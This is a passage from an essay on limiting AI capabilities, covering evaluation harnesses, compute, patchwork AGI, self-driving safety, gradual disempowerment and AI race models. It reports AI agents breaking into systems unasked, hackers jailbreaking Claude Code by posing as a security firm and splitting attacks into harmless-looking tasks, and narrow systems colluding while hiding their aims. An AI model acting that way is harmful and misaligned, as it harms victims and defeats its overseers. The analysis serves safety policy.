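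OpenAI had found the same effect a few weeks earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

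ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 70 percent on this test and used the Standard harness to certify models. Astra would have stayed under the limit at all six settings, so turning up the reasoning would not have revealed the problem. A customer using the other harness would have exceeded the limit at every setting. Cost would not have prevented this, because the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7 percent. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the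 model* that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. A certificate issued under one harness therefore covers the model only with that harness and the settings tested.

The games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, and the Standard harness deliberately provides little help with that, so much of the 37-point gain came from removing a handicap. A better harness wouldn't necessarily add as much to other abilities. Answering a single chemistry question, for example, doesn't require any memory between steps. The model also matters a great deal. On the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

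Outsiders can also build their own harness. NVIDIA connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to an agent system with a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. This setup completed all 183 levels of the public games with a perfect score, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 30 percent for Opus 5. NVIDIA warns that the difference does not measure what its system contributed, since the two runs used different settings and methods. NVIDIA also ran only the public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness. Still, a company that had not built the model got much better performance from it than the standard test had suggested.

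### Harnesses in ordinary work

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses on more practical work in *Finding the Right Fit*. They paired five models with four general harnesses, and also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 test, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with the OpenHands harness but only 19 with PI. Astra solved more with PI (38) than with OpenHands (31). A regulator would have ranked the two models differently depending on which harness it used.

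A developer can't avoid this by testing a model with its own product. Opus 5 solved 31 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, five fewer than in OpenHands, and Astra solved 35 in OpenAI's Codex, three fewer than in PI. Li and colleagues traced many failures to small design choices. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two of their tests hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs, nearly all by the model Kimi K3. Somebody could fix faults like these long after a model's release, and the model would then solve tasks it had failed in certification.

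Other comparisons found smaller effects or none. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether models had longer time horizons with those products than with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to chance, and Codex came out ahead only 14.5 percent of the time for GPT-5. But Claude Code did appear to make a difference on another programming test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on it with a standardized harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code.

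Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added common harness parts, such as file tools and planning lists, to a very simple harness. The full set raised two strong models' scores on building whole programs by 7.37 and 6.21 percentage points. On repairing existing code, elaborate harnesses mainly helped weaker models. On open-ended projects, only sufficiently capable models could use the added parts well. Because the effect depends on the task, a developer of limited AI can't assume that a weak model will gain little from a more elaborate harness.

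I take these results to mean that replacing one competent harness with another usually brings a modest gain, and that very large gains come when the first harness lacked something the task needed. Testers can catch many of those cases by trying several harnesses and using the model's highest score, but that score is only a lower bound on what later users will achieve.

### More computation per answer

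Even with the same harness, a model can do more if it is allowed to work longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this on hacking tasks, using a time horizon set at 80 percent success instead of METR's 50. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

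A test with a small token allowance misses the most worrying successes, which are on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. An agent with a small allowance can finish short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, so it may fail them even if it has the ability to do them. AISI also found that newer models usually benefit more from a larger allowance, so a test with a fixed allowance can miss more of what models can do as they improve.

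*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind several of these findings. The researchers gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and let them submit up to 999 answers. The model was told whether each answer was correct in one version, and only that its answer had been saved in the other. The researchers deliberately kept the methods simple, so they regard the gains as a lower bound.

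Computation beyond the usual allowance didn't improve any model's performance on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. AISI thinks computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. If so, extra tokens will weaken a limit on hacking faster than a limit on biology, because someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether it worked.

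A certificate should therefore state the largest token allowance that testers tried and whether the model was still improving when they stopped. If it was, the limit will weaken as computation gets cheaper. For example, if the price per token halved every year, an attacker with a fixed budget could buy 20 times as many tokens after a little over four years.

### Further training and the margin it requires

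The best-known attempt to put all such improvements on one scale dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute an ordinary model would need to match an improved one. If developers trained a model with compute *K*, and an ordinary model would need *K*′ to reach the same score as the improved version, then the compute-equivalent gain is

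*g* = *K*′ / *K*.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" covers 14 techniques, including further training, tools, better prompts and choosing the best of many answers. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. One team trained a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1 percent of the compute of its original training. The model then beat one trained with 20 times as much compute on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates.

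Such training usually cost less than 1 percent of the original run. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1 percent would be $500,000. Many organizations that could never pay to train a frontier model can afford that.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers instead of running experiments, and each applies only to particular tests. Developers have also built many of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into newer models, so adding them to a model from 2026 is unlikely to produce the same gains.

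A newer result suggests that the gain from further training depends on how well the model already suits its harness. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a system that uses rewards to train a model while it works inside an existing harness. Training with Polar improved the same model by 0.6 points in the harness made by the model's developer and by 22.6 points in Codex.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one that people consider dangerous. Their scale makes it possible to estimate how large the buffer has to be. Suppose that a model reaches the limit when its developer trains it with compute *K*ₘₐₓ, and that later improvements are worth a gain of *g*. The model will stay below the limit only if

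*K* < *K*ₘₐₓ / *g*.

With a gain *g* of 5, the developer may use at most 20 percent of *K*ₘₐₓ, and with a gain of 20, at most 5 percent. If the effects of two such improvements multiplied, the limit would fall to 1 percent, though Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much a combination can add. Because a larger buffer removes more useful ability, a developer will be tempted to assume a small *g*, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the value.

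### Groups of narrower systems

A limit on each system may not limit what several systems can do together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this version of the problem "patchwork AGI".

The argument starts from the fact that existing agents differ in skills, tools and access. One agent could write a financial report by asking a second to find market news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyze them. Businesses have reason to create many such specialists, because using the most powerful model for every task is expensive. Shared communication standards help the agents find each other and exchange work. As the network grows, it may become able to do any task that people routinely do, although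 nobody set out to build a general system.

We can express the problem with the lists of ability scores that Mateusz uses for his Goldilocks zone. Suppose that a harmful task requires a score of at least 7 in two abilities. System *A* has the scores (9, 2) and system *B* has (2, 9), so neither can do the task. If each can hand work to the other without losing anything, the pair's score in ability *k* is

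*c*ₖ(pair) = max(*c*ₖ(*A*), *c*ₖ(*B*)),

which gives (9, 9). Both systems are inside the zone but the pair is outside it.

In this example the systems only do what somebody asks. Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, has raised the further possibility that narrow systems might collude, cooperating toward something their operators never approved. To do so they would have to communicate, recognize a common aim and probably hide it, none of which a chess program can do. The danger is greater when a "narrow" service is a general model with a narrow job, as Drexler's translation service could be. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may be copies of the same model, which would make them less likely to disagree.

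The main reason for doubt is that groups of agents often coordinate badly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and total computation. On financial analysis, where agents can divide the work, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

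Agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages, and they use computation to coordinate. They also pass on each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured a 17.2-fold amplification of errors when agents worked independently, and a 4.4-fold amplification when a central coordinator checked the work. Groups tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues found that general-purpose helper agents can also reduce performance at building programs.

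This is good evidence that adding agents doesn't always produce a more capable system, but it is weaker evidence that a limit on individual systems is enough. Kim and colleagues gave the groups no extra computation or tools, whereas the patchwork argument is about agents that have something the others lack. Their 45 percent threshold is also less reassuring than it looks, because a limited system is supposed to have a low success rate on dangerous tasks, which leaves a group the most room to improve on it there. Users would need only one dangerous task that divides up as well as financial analysis does to break the limit.

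Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to grow slowly if connecting them remains difficult and expensive. But a better program for distributing work could make it grow suddenly, and patchwork AGI may arrive without a clear starting point. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work. They also suggest keeping markets for agents separate from the open internet and having people check outputs that affect the outside world. A developer of limited AI can start by testing the combinations of agents its customers are likely to use and restricting which other agents its system may call.

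### What a developer can do after release

How much of this a developer can correct depends on whether it published the weights or kept the model hosted on its own computers.

| Measure after release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | The developer can give risky abilities only to approved customers and change the tiers later | Everyone who downloads the weights has the same access |
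| Limits on actions and computation | The developer can cap tokens, restrict its own tools and refuse requests | The user sets the limits on their own computer |
| Retesting | The developer can retest and act on the result | The developer or anyone else can retest, but can only warn users |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut down the service | The developer can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies remain |

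OpenAI gave tiered access to Astra, reserving its full hacking ability for selected testers and defenders. A hosting company also controls some of the features that raise a model's score. OpenAI holds Astra's hidden reasoning on its own computers, so it could stop preserving that reasoning between requests if retesting showed that preserving it took the model over a limit. At the high reasoning setting, the two harnesses' scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 45 points. NVIDIA's result suggests that determined customers could recover some of the lost performance with their own memory system.

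The controls on a hosted model have other gaps. A customer can avoid a cap on computation by spreading a task over several accounts, and the company can't see what other systems the customer uses. People also find ways around refusals and identity checks. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase what it has already produced, which may include training material for other models. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations. This improved the small model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, for about 2.5 percent of its original training cost. Some of a dangerous model's abilities may therefore remain in customers' models after the company withdraws it.

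A developer that publishes weights has to do nearly all its safety work beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard for users to undo. It can also retrain a copy for harmful tasks, as a malicious user might, and use the result to decide whether to publish. The buffer for an open-weight model has to cover every improvement anyone will ever find, whereas the buffer for a hosted model only has to cover those people might find before the next test and during the time it takes to withdraw the model.

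Open-weight models lag by an estimated 3 to 12 months, but tests by Li and colleagues show that the gap varies widely between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 42.9 percent with its best harness, compared with 60.3 percent for Astra. On a set of professional tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 54.9 percent, slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and less than four points behind Astra. Kimi scored only 39.2 percent on the same tasks with OpenHands, so an evaluator using that harness would have thought open models were much further behind.

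If an open-weight model gains a restricted ability within a year, tiered access to the hosted version has delayed its spread by at most that year. Defenders can use the time to repair software before attackers have the same help. Restricting the ability for longer would require the developers of open-weight models to observe the limit too.

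## Watching for harm from systems that stay within the limit

A limit meant to prevent catastrophes still permits a lot of ordinary harm. People may trust a limited system too much, or use it to hurt others. If it is cheap and useful enough, it may also take over work that gives people influence over companies and governments. Testing whether one system stays within its limit won't reveal these harms, so somebody has to look for them while the system is in use. Cars are a good place to start because companies and regulators have studied limited automation on public roads for years.

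### Cars that need an attentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steers it within a lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent nearly three years investigating whether drivers did so. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

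In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control stayed on. In most of the remaining crashes, another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged.

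For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention.

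NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. If a driver turned the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, while competing systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. The name also suggested that the car could drive itself. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

Over-reliance can make a better system more dangerous. If a system makes *f* mistakes per mile and the driver catches a share *a* of them, the number of uncaught mistakes per mile is

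*f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose an early version of some driving software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and a nervous driver catches 99 percent of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and catches 80 percent, so one gets through every 50,000 miles. The risk has doubled even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar loss of attention among people who have to approve every action an AI agent takes. A developer who relies on human supervision therefore also has to test the supervisors, for example by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.

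The investigation shows how drivers fail but not how often. NHTSA started from crashes, so its figures leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. The automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. These figures can't show whether driving with Autopilot is safer per mile than driving without it.

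Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on driver attention. Quartz reported that when NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, it opened another into whether the remedy worked, because cars had crashed after receiving the new software.

### Cars that only drive in certain places

Waymo's taxis drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, so passengers don't have to pay attention. The company limits the taxis to mapped areas of particular cities.

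Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in a paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, it found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. It also found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

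By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo now reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. That works out to about 3 serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. These counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its researchers wrote the paper and the company produces the updates. But outsiders can check much of the work. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, and the company publishes a list linking its figures to the government's records. To estimate the human crash rate, its researchers used police records and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also added an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report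 to the police, but made no such adjustment for serious crashes.

The comparison leaves out freeways, so it supports a claim only about ordinary streets in certain cities. The evidence is also stronger in some of those cities than in others. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or the Atlanta area. Human drivers would have had about ten over the 67 million miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so its record there is impressive. They would have had about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove in the Atlanta area. If serious crashes happen independently, a service only as safe as human drivers would still have about a 15 percent chance of having none over that distance. Waymo needs to drive much farther in Atlanta before anyone can draw the same conclusion there.

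We can't use these numbers to rank Waymo against Tesla, because the two companies' cars drive on different roads and the studies measure different things. But a company can enforce a limit on where a car drives more easily than a requirement that the driver pay attention, because software can keep the car inside a mapped area but can only estimate whether the driver is attentive. NHTSA criticized Tesla for checking attention weakly while allowing drivers to use Autopilot in many places. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla in Virginia hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash, and a system confined to roads without cross traffic would not have been in use there.

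The developer of an AI that gives medical or legal advice can restrict its subject and the actions it may take, but has no equivalent of the street map that limits where a self-driving car can drive. The harm the AI causes is also harder to measure. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, how often they crash, and roughly how often people crash on the same streets. A chatbot company can count conversations, but it seldom learns what customers did with the advice or whether they would have made the same mistakes without it.

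### Misuse of a permitted system

Other harms are deliberate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did most of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

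In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems without anyone asking them to, but in the espionage campaign they did what their users wanted. Theft from a few organizations is far from a catastrophe, so a limit that ruled out only catastrophes would have permitted this model. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it ran the model on its own computers and could examine how customers used it. If the hackers had downloaded an open-weight model, their victims would have had to detect the attacks themselves.

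### How people could lose influence gradually

Careful monitoring of each customer would still miss harm that comes from millions of legitimate uses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could permanently deprive humanity of control over its future even if no system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures usually give people at least some of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people completely. They think this dependence, which is easy to overlook because people have never lived without it, may matter more than voting.

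Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, companies that use it will outcompete those that keep employing people. Workers will then have less to spend, companies will have less reason to make what workers want, and strikes will no longer stop production. The change could begin before AI can do the work, because companies and students may stop investing in skills that they expect it to take over. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would not be evidence that the danger was absent.

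Culture has had a different safeguard. Ideas that badly damaged the communities that held them tended to disappear when those communities failed. Once AI systems can write, choose and spread ideas themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and newspapers published its conversations, which became training data for later models, and users can now easily get other companies' models to imitate Sydney. The researchers admit that this did little harm.

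Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would depend on its people even less, and those police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin.

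Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can just move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. This protects people from poverty, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies enriched by AI can also lobby and advertise to weaken the rules that restrain them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worst one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

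In this account, gradual disempowerment can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, but AI has to become competitive with people at almost everything. The risk from limited AI therefore depends on which limit developers choose. A limit on hacking and helping to make weapons would hardly slow disempowerment, because a system without those abilities might still do the accounts, write the news and decide who receives benefits. Limits on breadth and independence would slow it more, because they would leave many jobs that only people could do. Aguirre's proposal comes closest to this, since he wants to avoid systems that can replace people wholesale.

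### Whether everyone would lose influence

The most detailed objections come from Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of how much developers can improve finished models. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own the companies, land and computers. All income goes to those owners unless AI systems earn wages, which governments can tax. The owners would also be able to choose what kinds of culture to pay for. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than everyone losing it.

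He also doubts that the heads of leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and if their AI were honest, it would warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his whole response, including this estimate, as very rough.

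Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not protect people during rapid change. Defenders of their argument add that property is only as safe as the government that enforces it, and that people who live entirely on investments, unlike workers, can't earn more if they lose their savings. These defenders also compare future owners to the British monarch, in whose name officials still collect taxes but who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that kings lost their power through civil wars and revolutions, which everyone would have noticed.

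Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of alignment. Davidson imagines AI that tells each person the truth and represents that person's interests. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument expect ministries and corporations to train AI to serve the institution, whose interests may not match those of its minister or chief executive, let alone those of the public. Duvenaud argues that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user would not end the competition that displaces people.

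Davidson's objection is reassuring for the people who would own the AI, but much less so for everyone else. Most supporters of limited AI would still consider it an unacceptable harm if a few people ruled and the rest had no influence. His argument is more useful for predicting who would resist the change and who would profit from it.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance almost completely, and that every feedback in their account makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps before it happens. Their protests, conflicts and new laws could stop or redirect the process. The campaign to ban superintelligence is already an example. However, people may find it harder to organize against thousands of separate decisions to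 automate an office than against a single frightening technology.

Davidson also suggests dealing with these problems as they emerge, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it. That may be the best reason to let limited AI spread while watching its effects. This approach requires a measurement that gives warning while people still have enough influence to act.

### Employment of young workers as an early sign

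Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what shares of national income go to workers and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws become. Employment is easier to measure than most of these. If AI were starting to replace people, it might affect beginners first, because companies often give them routine work that is easy to check.

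In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do, and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers in exposed jobs were therefore

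1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

below where they would have been if their employment had kept pace. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses from AI and warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap for young workers. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

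Google economists blamed higher interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work is a more serious explanation. It makes beginners harder to train and supervise, and language models can do many of the jobs that people can do from home.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this in *The Broken Ladder* with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations' rankings for AI exposure and remote work had a correlation of 0.77. A correlation that high can make the effect of one look like the effect of the other. Suppose remote work reduced the share of new hires going to beginners by 5 percentage points and AI had no effect. If we treat 0.77 as an ordinary correlation and measure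 both kinds of exposure on the same scale, researchers who ignored remote work would wrongly attribute a fall of about 3.9 points (0.77 × 5) to AI.

When Lambert and Schindler analyzed AI and remote work separately, each appeared to reduce the share of beginners in highly exposed occupations by 4 to 5 points by 2025, compared with much less exposed ones. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. They also found that employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer beginners than similar employers that had not. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, which also fits the remote work explanation.

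Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work would not explain why the losses are concentrated where AI replaces tasks. Their finding that only young workers fell behind is weaker evidence against the remote work explanation, since remote work would also hurt beginners most. The two studies also measure different things. Lambert and Schindler study the share of new hires who are beginners up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count everyone employed up to June 2026. AI could have become more important in the months after Lambert and Schindler's data end, and they say that their results don't rule out strong effects on the labor market.

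Exposure only indicates what AI could do, so studies of actual use provide another check. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about AI use to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that the study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That was before companies had capable agents, so the result is reassuring about early chatbots but is much weaker evidence about the systems of 2026.

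The evidence therefore points to a real and growing gap for young workers, and AI is one plausible cause. This gap is at most an early sign of gradual disempowerment. A 24-year-old who can't get a job in software has lost income and experience, but voters and consumers as a group have not yet lost their influence. The gap would be a more serious sign if it spread to experienced workers, total employment in exposed occupations fell, or wages made up a shrinking share of national income.

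Waiting for all of that could take too long. Beginners learn on the job how to recognize bad work, and many later supervise others. If companies stop training them, fewer people will eventually be able to notice an AI's mistakes. Employers could check for this by regularly testing how well their staff catch errors, as Tesla needed to do with its drivers.

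## Holding the limit when rivals do not

A company can choose a sensible limit, test its systems and watch for harm, and still lose customers to a competitor that ignores the limit. If it then raises its limit to keep up, the restraint claim fails, even if neither company wanted this. Researchers described this pressure mathematically years before ChatGPT, and the conduct of the leading AI companies in 2026 gave a better idea of how strong it is.

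### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

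A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the spread of ability, *μ*, is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All of them are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*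 on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

(*ε*/*μ*) × *se* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity were halved, two teams would choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams would fall to 60 percent. Low safety also hurts the teams themselves. With five teams and *e* = 1, each can expect a payoff of 0.04. Each would expect 0.2 if they all chose complete safety, but no team can bring that about alone.

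Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. The table gives the chance of disaster with *μ* = *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. If everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Its safety level is

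*s* = Δ/*e*,

where Δ is its lead in ability over the second team, again with a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish their progress. OpenAI has decided to publish the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, although NDTV Profit notes that the figures are commercially sensitive. In the race model, such openness could make a close race more dangerous. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real companies can't agree on a shared limit unless they know how far along the others are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

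The model leaves out other things that matter for limited AI. It has a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can catch up. Every team in the model has to race, so none can choose to build something weaker and leave the powerful AI unbuilt. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page suggested adding a government regulator. The comments also include the suggestion that teams may need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world.

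Safety might also attract customers or staff. Suppose that each unit of safety earned a team a small reward *b*, whether or not it won. The same calculation would then give

*s* = *μ*(1/*n* + *b*)/*e*.

For two teams with *μ* = *e* = 1, a reward of 0.1 would raise the safety level from 0.5 to 0.6. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes such rewards exist and calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

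The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence at the same time, which encourages others to do so too. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage Lawfare quotes. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others. In the race model, a third team lowers everyone's safety level from 0.5 to 0.33, and *b* would have to be about 0.17 to bring it back to 0.5. The model can't represent Anthropic's main hope, that a more careful company wins, because its teams are all alike.

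### Whether racing is worth it

States face a similar choice, but with more at stake. People who want their country to race to AGI fear domination by whoever builds it first. They also argue that racing would bring AGI's benefits sooner, and that AI-driven research could quickly turn a small lead into a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a set of payoffs, then revise two of them.

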